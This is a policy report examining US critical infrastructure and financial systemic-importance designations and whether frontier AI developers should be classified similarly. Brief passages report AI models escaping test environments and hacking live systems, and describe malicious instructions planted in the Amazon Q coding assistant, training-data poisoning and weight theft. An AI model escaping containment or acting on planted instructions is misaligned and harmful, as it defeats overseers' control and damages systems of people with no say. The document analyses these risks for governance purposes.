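# Critical infrastructure and systemic importance designations, and what they teach about classifying frontier AI

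## What it means to designate a company or a sector

A designation is an official decision that a named sector, company or model falls in a category carrying special duties, supervision or support. Governments use designations where the failure of one organisation, or one kind of service, would hurt many people who have no dealings with it. The United States has designated whole sectors, such as energy and water, as critical infrastructure, and individual insurers and lenders as systemically important. Policymakers and researchers are now asking whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should be designated in a similar way, and if so, who should decide and on what evidence.

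Two other legal tools serve a similar purpose to designation. An automatic threshold is a numerical line, such as assets, revenue or training compute, that brings a company or model under a rule without a separate decision. A licence is a permission that a company must obtain before it begins an activity. American financial regulation uses all three tools. A bank's charter is a licence, which it needs before it can take deposits. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced Supervision and Prudential Standards for Nonbank Financial Companies*, a bank holding company with $250 billion in total assets automatically faces tougher federal standards, even if no regulator has found that particular bank dangerous. An insurer of the same size is exempt from those standards unless the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of U.S. regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designates it, which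 means deciding by name that the company should be covered.

The three tools differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. An applicant for a licence has to wait. A company that crosses a threshold comes under the rule anyway. A company that nobody designates carries on as before. CIGFO, a council of inspectors general that reviews FSOC, covered December 2019 to July 2024 in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). FSOC's designations committee did not meet in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were watching for risks in the meantime, so the missed meetings are not evidence of neglect, but they do show that a power to designate can go unused for years, unlike an asset threshold.

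A threshold uses a number as a proxy for danger, so it can capture harmless companies and miss dangerous ones. A company that knows the threshold can also arrange its affairs to stay below it. A designating body can assess the company itself, but this takes time, evidence and a good deal of argument.

### The two model regimes

U.S. critical infrastructure policy grew out of a fear of attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces current policy to a 1998 directive in which President Clinton ordered agencies to work with private owners to protect the systems that keep the economy and government running from physical and cyber attacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wrote the definition still in use. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United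 States that ..." of them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 helped widen the policy's focus from terrorism to all hazards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now coordinates the protection of 16 designated sectors, mostly through voluntary partnerships, since private companies own much of the infrastructure.

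The regime for systemically important financial companies answered a different problem, which was that a company could have regulators but none responsible for it as a whole. The insurer American International Group (AIG) was one such company. *Testimony of Amias Gerety* (2024), given to Congress by a former Treasury official who was FSOC's first staff member, describes how AIG used the size and stability of its life insurance business to support what was in effect an offshore hedge fund. The fund made risky bets on subprime mortgages through derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) that fell outside securities, futures and insurance oversight. When the bets failed in 2008, the government rescued AIG because it feared what a collapse would do to everyone else.

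Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created FSOC and let it place a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. A company whose distress could threaten the financial system in this way is a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI. FSOC designated four nonbank companies in 2013 and 2014, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) lists as AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. By 2018 all four were out again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). (The statute speaks of a "determination" where most people say "designation". FSOC treats the words as interchangeable.)

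### The working parts of a designation regime

Any designation regime has to settle seven questions, discussed here in order because a regime can get one right and still fail on the next.

A designation must first specify the unit that carries the label, and similar assets can be divided into units differently. When the Department of Homeland Security asked for nominations to a national list of critical assets in the 2000s, San Francisco entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately, according to the Congressional Research Service. In finance, the dispute is between an entity-based approach, which attaches oversight to a particular company and covers everything it does, and an activities-based approach, which attaches oversight to a product or practice, whichever company engages in it. Gerety argues that only an entity-based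 approach could have dealt with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which lost money in several lines of business at once and had borrowed until its assets were 31 times its capital. FSOC currently leans toward the activities-based approach. Under its proposed guidance, in the Federal Register (2026), it would turn to single companies only where that approach cannot, or does not, deal adequately with the risk. A company designation must also specify whether it covers affiliates, meaning companies that control the designated company, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.

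The criteria come next, and they are the features that count as reasons for the label. The U.S. Code's *Council authority* pages and the section after them let FSOC designate a company if either distress at the company or the nature of its activities "could pose a threat" to US financial stability, and they list considerations to weigh. Because the standard is "could," the council has to judge harm that has not happened. Gerety points out the paradox that the council will never get credit for preventing a crisis that did not occur. Critics also cannot easily prove that a given designation was unnecessary.

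Besides criteria, a regime needs a cut-off that sets how much is enough. The cut-off can be a number or a verbal standard, and officials can reword a verbal standard without changing the criteria. FSOC's 2023 framework interpreted a threat to financial stability to mean events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The 2026 proposal would require an impairment sufficient to inflict severe damage on the broader economy, which is a higher bar under the same statute. Numerical cut-offs create another difficulty, because a company a dollar over the line may face a wholly different set of rules from a company a dollar under it. Congress anticipated this problem in the U.S. Code's *Registration of nonbank financial companies supervised by the Board of Governors* and the section that follows it, which require FSOC to avoid, as far as possible, recommending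 standards that would undergo "sharp, discontinuous changes" when a company's characteristics change only slightly.

The President names critical infrastructure sectors by directive. An FSOC designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, who in effect has a veto. The company gets notice and a hearing. These steps protect companies from careless decisions, but they take time, and the company may change greatly before they are finished. Gerety estimates that FSOC's 2019 guidance, which also put activities first, would have stretched a designation to six years or more. Lehman had total assets of $202 billion six years before it failed, and in the spring of its last year it described a gross balance sheet regularly above $1 trillion. The six-year estimate comes from opponents of the 2019 guidance and is untested, because FSOC designated no company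 under it. Even a process half as long would be slow for an industry in which a new generation of models arrives within months.

A company can infer little from the word "designation" alone, because the consequences vary so much. A designated financial company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days and then meet stricter standards, which may include capital requirements, limits on borrowing and a plan for its own orderly failure. A critical infrastructure designation mostly brings help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists benefits including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. This difference largely explains why MetLife fought its designation while several industries have asked to be designated critical infrastructure. The help can also end while the designation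 remains. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended coordination mechanisms that had supported the sector partnerships since 2006, but the 16 sectors kept their designation.

Court review matters more when a designation has greater consequences. The U.S. Code lets companies challenge FSOC's final determinations in court, and MetLife did so to overturn its designation in 2016. A company has little reason to sue over a sector label that imposes few duties by itself.

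Finally, a SIFI can shed its designation by persuading FSOC that it no longer poses a threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, this gives a company a reason to become safer, but it also allows new members of the council to undo their predecessors' decisions when nothing about the company has changed. A sector can lose its designation only through a new directive or an act of Congress, though the designation carries so few burdens that companies in a sector have had little reason to seek its removal.

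### Frontier AI and two kinds of risk

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The definition moves with the technology, which makes it awkward to write into law, and several laws therefore lean on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as

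training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a little over the line in the EU's AI Act. A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is the great attraction of the measure. But the sum leaves out the quality of the data and the cleverness of the method, so two models with equal compute may differ widely in what they can do.

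A regime for such companies could guard against two different kinds of risk. Dependence risk is harm that follows when a service many others rely on stops or is corrupted. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) gives the example of an AI-enabled control system failing at a water utility and the pipes running dry. Capability risk is harm that follows from what a model can do or be used to do, however few customers it has. Johnson reports, for example, that frontier models have escaped from test environments and hacked live systems on the internet. Such break-ins can harm people who have never bought anything from the developer.

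The distinction matters because the two risks can call for opposite remedies. Switching the system off would cause the harm in the water utility's case but stop it in the hacking case. A regulator worried about dependence will want backups and continuity of service, whereas one worried about capability will want testing, containment and a reliable way to stop the system. The two risks also require different evidence. Market share and customer lists show a good deal about dependence but almost nothing about a model that a laboratory has built and not released. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that internal deployments often come before external ones and involve the most capable versions.

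The older regimes mainly addressed dependence risk. "Incapacity or destruction" describes services that stop, and "material financial distress" describes companies that can no longer pay. But dams are also a critical infrastructure sector, and a burst dam floods people who never used its electricity. FSOC can also act on the nature of a company's activities without predicting its distress. Still, neither regime had to deal with a product that might do its worst damage while working exactly as its user intended, so their criteria are likely to have gaps there when applied to AI.

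### Why the question is live in late 2026

Governments have begun to classify AI developers, but by different tests. California's frontier AI law uses training compute and, for its heavier duties, revenue as well. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and federal measures use their own criteria. A developer can therefore be singled out in one jurisdiction but not in another.

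Some groups are also campaigning for the older kind of label. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed in June that AI data centers become the 17th critical infrastructure sector. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for a designation covering the whole AI sector. Supporters stress protection against attacks that could spread from AI systems to the services built on them. Critics suspect other motives. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports a warning from unnamed sources that the label would serve largely to increase surveillance of the industry's opponents. This prediction is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous, but a critical infrastructure label does open channels between companies and law enforcement, as well as between companies and safety officials.

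Mehta would instead borrow from finance by creating a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" that face stricter requirements because of their capabilities, their concentration of computing power or the number of systems built on them. The sector label would mostly help AI companies, while Mehta's tier would mostly impose obligations on them, so people who support "designating AI" can want nearly opposite policies.

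## How a sector becomes critical infrastructure, and whether AI should

Presidents set the US list of critical infrastructure sectors by directive. In a review ordered by Congress, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least 12 changes to the list since 1996. At least six of them also changed which federal agency was responsible for which sector.

### How the list took shape

A 1996 executive order named eight kinds of infrastructure as vital, including telecommunications, electric power, banking and water supply. Two years later, President Clinton's directive PDD-63 listed 12 sectors and gave each a lead agency, with the Treasury responsible for banking and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The directive covered only systems essential to the "minimum operations of the economy and government," a definition that the Congressional Research Service calls austere.

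Under the 2001 statutory definition, a system or asset is critical infrastructure if its "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating. Officials therefore have to identify particular systems and assets to protect, based on what would happen if they stopped working. The statute does not specify how much harm counts as debilitating or name any sectors, so presidents were free to choose the sectors.

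The 2002 homeland security strategy had a broad list of 14 sectors, including postal services and national monuments. HSPD-7, President George W. Bush's directive of December 2003, let the Secretary of Homeland Security add more, and in 2008 the secretary added critical manufacturing. PPD-21, President Obama's directive of February 2013, merged monuments into government facilities and postal services into transportation, leaving today's 16 sectors.

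| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
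| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

President Biden replaced PPD-21 in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). He kept the 16 sectors, confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator, and told CISA to identify individual organizations of special importance (covered in the next section). The memorandum's future is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it within 180 days and called for state and local governments to take on more of the work. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting policy documents were still not available.

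### What the label brings

The President usually decides what goes on the list, although homeland security secretaries have added to it at least twice. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required the secretary to evaluate the list and recommend changes to the President. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, the government must publish any designation in the Federal Register. The procedure is much simpler than FSOC's, with no council vote and no hearing for the companies concerned.

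Each sector has a lead agency, formally called a "sector risk management agency." By statute, it assesses the sector's risks, recommends security measures, shares threat information, helps during incidents and chairs a council of the government bodies with a stake in the sector. A company can ignore the recommendations, and it decides for itself whether it belongs to the sector, since the partnerships rely on owners and operators to identify themselves as members.

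Binding rules for infrastructure mostly come from ordinary regulators acting under other laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, regulates civilian reactors. The Transportation Security Administration had authority over pipelines for years but preferred voluntary cooperation. It ordered operators to report incidents and submit risk assessments only after a 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

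One law does impose a duty based on sector membership. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required CISA to make certain companies in the sectors report cyber incidents and ransomware attacks. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover companies above a size threshold and some smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still arranging meetings to hear how it might reduce the burden of the rule.

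Companies also get some legal protection. A 2002 law keeps information about vulnerabilities confidential when a company shares it with the department in good faith. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats.

It is hard to say whether all this makes infrastructure safer. GAO, the audit office of Congress, collected written responses from all 16 sectors for a 2023 review. Agency officials told the auditors that voluntary participation and limited resources made it difficult to see a sector's security problems. Only the EPA had procedures for tracking whether its efforts as a lead agency worked.

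### CISA's test for a new sector

The 2021 review also proposed a way to judge candidates. CISA would work through five questions with other agencies and with industry:

1. Does the candidate form a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
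4. Does it face risks that existing policies and governance structures do not fully address?
5. Do its main participants need a partnership beyond the collaboration they already have?

If all five answers are yes, CISA should recommend designation. The department warned against treating the questions as a fixed algorithm, because the answers depend on judgment and on who takes part in the discussion.

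*The Invisible Backbone*, the August 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that argues for an AI sector, reduces the five questions to four by merging the first two into a test of coherence. It also makes the last question easier to pass. CISA considers whether a sector needs partnership as well as whether it would benefit, while ARI asks only whether it would "meaningfully benefit," and almost any industry would benefit from free help.

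### Elections got in, and space did not

In August 2016, amid concern about Russian hacking, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure in talks with state officials. Many objected. States run American elections, and the officials feared that the designation would lead to federal control. Some also doubted that it would give them anything they couldn't already get by asking. Georgia's secretary of state, Brian Kemp, was among the most outspoken opponents.

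The secretary went ahead on January 6, 2017, two weeks before leaving office. He used the designation power described in Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) to make election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities. The subsector included polling places, voter registration databases and voting machines, among other things. He said publicly that the step did not mean a federal takeover or regulation of elections. The National Association of Secretaries of State still passed a resolution against the designation in February.

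The takeover did not happen, and eight years later the same association wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security to praise CISA's cybersecurity services, polling place assessments and threat briefings. Within weeks of that letter, in March 2025, the administration canceled federal funding for the center through which election offices shared threat information. Election infrastructure is still a subsector, but the label brought less federal control than state officials had expected and did not guarantee lasting help.

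Space companies, by contrast, wanted a designation but have not received one. The industry founded a center for sharing threat information in 2019, and members of two successive Congresses introduced bills to create a space sector. The 2021 review recommended evaluating both space and the bioeconomy against CISA's questions. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank continuing the work of a congressional commission, argued that adversaries were already attacking space systems and that other sectors depended on them. It also acknowledged that the Defense Department and the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over much of the field.

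Biden's 2024 memorandum did not add space or the bioeconomy as a sector. According to ARI, senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense," and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, gave Johnson a more bureaucratic explanation. He said that every agency has to agree on which of them will lead a sector, and that it was very hard to find one to lead space.

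### A category too broad for rules

*Critical Risks*, published in early 2024 by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that "critical infrastructure" now covers so much that Congress cannot safely base AI regulation on it. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and vehicle paint. The transportation sector includes vanpools, and commercial facilities include casinos and hotels. According to CISA documents, chemicals, commercial facilities and healthcare account for 25, 20 and 17.4 percent of GDP, which Mercatus adds up to more than half the economy. The category is clearly broad, though the sum may count some activity twice because these sectors buy from one another.

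Mercatus concedes that the sectors' breadth originally had a purpose. Officials created the sectors after the September 11 attacks to share information, and for that it is better to include too many companies than too few. The breadth becomes a problem when lawmakers use the list for something else. One Senate bill on AI would have covered systems with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The bill was intended to regulate lightly, but Mercatus thinks it would have covered driverless ride-hailing and the software that controls cooling in data centers.

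Something similar happened in March 2020, when CISA published advice on which infrastructure workers states might exempt from COVID-19 workplace closures. CISA said the advice was not binding, but some states wrote it into their own policies, which gave it legal force.

An AI sector would have the same weakness, because it would put a startup with one chatbot in the same category as OpenAI. That is fine for sharing threat briefings, but for a costly duty, the difficult part would be deciding which companies in the sector it should cover.

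### Does AI pass the four tests?

ARI's proposed AI sector would cover any organization, facility or technology whose "primary purpose" is to build, train, deploy or run AI systems. That includes model developers, data centers, AI chip designers and makers, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Power and communications equipment would stay in its own sector unless it was built for AI computing or becomes an inherent part of AI operations.

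The proposal is weakest on coherence. "Primary purpose" fits a company such as Anthropic well enough, but it fits Google or Microsoft badly because both run large businesses that have little to do with AI. Under the rule about power and communications equipment, the sector's boundary would also change with each new arrangement between a utility and a data center. ARI's answer is to have CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classify systems by how advanced they are, where they are used and what harm they could do. That may be sensible, but it postpones deciding who belongs in the sector. The American Security Project's proposal for a sector of data centers alone is tidier, but it leaves out the developers whose models create capability risk.

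The space precedent makes the problem worse, since officials rejected a space sector partly because space was already part of so many others. ARI's best evidence that AI matters is that other sectors use it everywhere. That evidence supports the claim that disrupting AI would have a debilitating effect, but it weakens the claim that AI is a coherent sector.

On debilitating effect, ARI offers plenty of evidence of use. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local ones said they used AI applications at least several times a week. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools daily. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology and probably understate present use. But use is weaker than dependence. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot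 would be slower without it, and a slower official is a long way from a debilitated country. To pass the test properly, ARI would need to show what stops when the AI stops, and for how long. (A later section takes up ways to measure this.)

The evidence of vulnerability is stronger. Johnson reports disruption to critical internet services after Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and after a Ukrainian drone strike on a Russian online retailer. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept them from running. ARI also cites NIST's warning about "algorithmic monoculture," in which many organizations rely on the same model and so can all fail in the same way at once.

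The Amazon Q case also shows that the statute's phrase "incapacity or destruction" poorly describes some AI failures. The coding assistant never stopped working, and a successful attack might have left it working while it damaged its users' systems. CISA's list of national critical functions, a separate framework from the agency's early years, has better wording that covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction." An AI designation would benefit from using the same wording.

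As evidence of the governance gap, ARI lists threats that it says have no parallel in other sectors. Attackers can poison training data, steal a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), or distill the model by querying it many times and training a copy on its answers. ARI argues that no existing authority manages these risks at the scale at which the country now uses AI.

This is largely right, but a sector designation would fill only part of the gap. It can name a lead agency and get companies and officials talking. It creates no new power to set or enforce security standards, which is why ARI also asks Congress to act. The gap has also changed, because several agencies now have a role. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, an executive order of June 2026 gives CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency shared responsibility for setting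 up classified tests of AI models. The Brennan Center wants Congress to settle who leads and who is accountable.

Coordination is a good reason to designate AI as critical infrastructure, at least in principle. Companies can defend their own systems, but ARI points out that their protection "stops at the firm's perimeter," while an attack on one model can spread to everything built on it. A 2013 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found strong communities of interest in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. They were strongest where a trade or professional association brought together companies that faced the same specific threats. Frontier AI developers are few and face the same thieves, so they look more like the sectors with strong communities. In food and agriculture, by contrast, the center for sharing threat information closed in 2008 because too few companies used it.

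The difficulty is that the government's system for working with critical sectors is unsettled. When the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework for confidential partnership meetings in March 2025, it also ended an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, one of the few bodies that already did this kind of work for AI. A replacement framework, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that it was an open question whether the new arrangement would improve on the old one, and that the existing sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

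### A new sector or part of an old one

AI companies may already be in a critical infrastructure sector. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, which covers most of ARI's AI sector. Hayden expects frontier models, at least, to count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps through the IT or telecommunications sectors. He also said ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, the government could add the main AI developers without a new directive.

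The overlap matters for ARI's argument that designation would make AI companies report cyber incidents under the 2022 act. Under CISA's proposed rule, a company would identify with whichever sector best matched its business. A large AI developer would probably have to report even if AI had no sector of its own, because it would still be a large software company.

ARI can fairly reply that a general IT sector may neglect threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. An AI subsector within IT would address much of that concern. The government made elections a subsector in 2017 without having to define a new sector.

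GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports a more basic objection from CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, who regards AI as a product of critical infrastructure. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving data centers and communications networks as examples. ARI would prefer CISA to lead a new sector, but Andersen wants the agency to move away from broad sectors and concentrate on the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm.

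Andersen's view makes sense for an outage, because if one data center fails, another can run the same model. It makes less sense for a corrupted model, which would misbehave in every data center that ran it. Protecting the infrastructure it runs on would not help, because the fault is in the model itself.

### Who would lead

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the ARI report, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice to lead an AI sector. It has a mandate to coordinate across government and experience with eight other sectors, and AI cuts across most of them. Hayden predicted a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described one already under way in May, over whether advanced AI testing belonged in Commerce, the more civilian setting, or elsewhere in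 government.

Representative Andy Ogles raised the same confusion over data centers, complaining that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk or leading the response to an attack, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This is a real argument for designation, which would force the government to choose an agency. But the government can also decline to choose, as it did with space, and leave the candidate sector with nothing.

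CISA's own condition weakens its claim. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that it did not replace its chief AI officer. Other agencies got initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, but CISA did not. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026) criticized both the administration for dismantling partnership bodies and Congress for letting unrelated disputes block cybersecurity legislation.

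By autumn, CISA's role in AI policy looked even smaller. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that the group did not include CISA, and experts warned that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. In September, Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, had reported that Andersen wanted staff who could "pivot from day to day." Generalists may suit an agency that has shrunk, but a lead agency for AI would need people who understand how developers train models and protect their weights.

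The administration has meanwhile stressed what AI can do for infrastructure. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants to use AI to defend these systems and has urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working inside them. This approach puts the responsibility on the companies that use AI and requires no new sector.

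### Protection more than oversight

Much of ARI's proposal would help the AI industry. The lead agency could coordinate financing and emergency powers to secure supply chains, and speed up permitting for construction. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with companies. Companies would also face incident reporting and security standards, but the government would need legislation to make the standards enforceable. These measures deal almost entirely with attacks on AI systems, so a developer could comply in full and still release a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

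Better security reduces one capability risk, that a thief will steal a model's weights and run it without the developer's controls. The larger worry is that officials might rely on partnership instead of rules, as they did with pipelines, where the regulator left its powers unused until a crisis. Companies may report embarrassing failures to the government only if the reports stay private, but that makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether anyone acted on them.

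The label may still be useful for oversight. In the oil and gas industry, the Congressional Research Service found the most active voluntary partnerships in heavily regulated areas such as offshore drilling. The less regulated onshore companies had produced nothing comparable. This is only one industry, but the pattern suggests that companies take partnership more seriously when a regulator backs it. If so, a designation would work better as an addition to binding AI rules than as a first step toward them.

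### Starting from the companies that use AI

In their December 2026 Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues look instead at what happens when power companies, transport operators and communications networks build AI into their core operations. Utilities went through a similar change in the 1990s, when they began connecting their systems to the internet, and they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues argue that the stakes are higher with AI because, as it gradually takes over human work, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. They recommend that operators build in safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

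Kolasky, who co-wrote the paper, also told Johnson that he expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches. An operator knows what its AI controls and whether staff could run the plant by hand, which no developer can know for every customer. In some sectors, the operator also already answers to a regulator with real powers.

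But an operator knows only about its own systems. A hundred water utilities might each have a sound backup plan without knowing that they all rely on the same model, or that their backups do too. Someone has to look at the supplier to find that out. This is the best argument for treating AI developers as infrastructure in their own right. The argument does not apply to a powerful model that a developer keeps for internal use, because no utility depends on it.

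## How single companies are picked out within critical infrastructure

The 16 sectors cover so many companies that membership does little to help officials decide where to send scarce help or whom to burden with costly duties. The United States first tried to narrow the field by listing assets, with poor results. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Homeland Security database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then ordered a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic. Officials came to judge nominations by potential deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and harm to national security. In May 2021 this list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. But CISA told GAO's auditors that the results were of little use. Some states declined to take part, several because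 they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a system failure.

A list of companies is more practical in one respect, because a company has someone to call and a budget for security.

### The section 9 list and its technology exemption

Section 9 of President Obama's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Executive Order 13636, February 2013) told the Secretary of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyber incident could plausibly have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. "Catastrophic" is a higher bar than the "debilitating" impact in the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. The secretary had to apply "consistent, objective criteria" and update the list every year, but the order set no numerical cut-off.

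The department notified each company confidentially and gave it the basis for the decision, and the company could ask the department to reconsider. The order created no rights that a company could enforce in court. It also gave agencies no new regulatory power, so a listed company had little reason to contest its listing. Its staff received priority for security clearances, and agencies reported to the President on the extent to which listed companies took part in a voluntary cybersecurity program.

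Five years later, the department asked other agencies what they could do for these companies. Many of the powers they named were already in use for general cybersecurity, according to DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018). Its recommendations included better access to classified information and a program office to support the listed companies. The program was meant to put these companies first, but it lacked these basic things. The department also proposed to explore a more "functions-based" way of choosing companies, which would start from an essential service and work back to the companies that provide it.

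Section 9 also barred the secretary from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services," which matters a good deal for AI. The exemption seems to cover a chatbot sold to the public, as a consumer service, and a model licensed to businesses, as a commercial product. A hosted model that a bank reaches over the internet is harder to place because it is a commercial service, and the order exempts commercial *products* and consumer *services*. Cloud computing is hard to place for the same reason. When Congress later considered a successor to the list, lawmakers discussed whether to include cloud providers, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of news for government contractors.

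### The Solarium bargain

In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress had set up to rethink cyber defense, proposed a successor category called "systemically important critical infrastructure." According to Federal Times' *A new label to better protect critical infrastructure* (2020), the label would go to entities that run systems whose disruption could have "cascading, destabilizing effects" on security, the economy, or public health and safety.

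The commission wanted companies with the label to report incidents and meet security standards. In return, the government would offer them intelligence and other resources, and those that complied would get a liability shield if attackers struck, according to CIO Dive. Making the shield conditional was sensible because it gave companies a reason to accept the new duties without protecting careless ones from lawsuits.

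Several versions reached Congress. In October 2021 Representative John Katko introduced the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), which would have directed CISA to identify such infrastructure. Another proposal, described in PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for "Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure"*, would have rewarded owners for meeting security baselines, for example with priority for federal aid after an attack. In July 2022 Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the commission, offered an amendment that resembled a formal designation regime. Under its text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), the secretary would set criteria, designate entities and keep a register of them. The secretary would also have to notify a company within 30 days of adding it to the register or removing it, and explain why.

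None of this became law. Supporters disagreed about whether the main duty, incident reporting, should be voluntary, as Katko wanted, or mandatory, as Langevin and Representative Yvette Clarke wanted. The House put Langevin's plan into its annual defense bill, but the final bill left it out after industry groups, including banking associations, objected that it would duplicate rules they already faced. By then Congress had passed its 2022 incident reporting law, which covered companies across all sectors. That probably weakened the case for the bargain, since the government already had one of the main things it wanted without offering a liability shield for poor security.

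CISA had begun planning without waiting for Congress. Jen Easterly, its director at the time, said the agency was already "thinking through the model," but conceded that without legislation it could not reward companies for meeting standards or penalize those that fell short, according to ExecutiveGov (2021).

### The list ordered in 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, revived the idea but left out the bargain. It directed CISA to regularly identify "systemically important entities". These are organizations that own, operate or otherwise control infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause nationally significant and cascading harm.

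The word "malfunction" would cover a case like the attack on Amazon Q, which does not fit the statute's wording well. The new list also satisfies the section 9 requirement, but the memorandum leaves out the exemption for commercial products and consumer services, so an AI developer has a weaker argument for exclusion than it would have had in 2013. It could still argue that a model is not critical infrastructure at all, and CISA's current leadership might agree.

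The list is secret, like its predecessor. It guides federal help, and regulators "will consider" it, where appropriate, when they apply risk management requirements. A listed company might therefore face closer attention from a regulator that already has power over it, but the listing creates no duties by itself. CSC 2.0, the project that continues the commission's work, asked the next administration and Congress to spell out the benefits and burdens of being listed, and made this the top priority in its *Top 10 Recommendations for the Incoming Administration and Congress* (2024).

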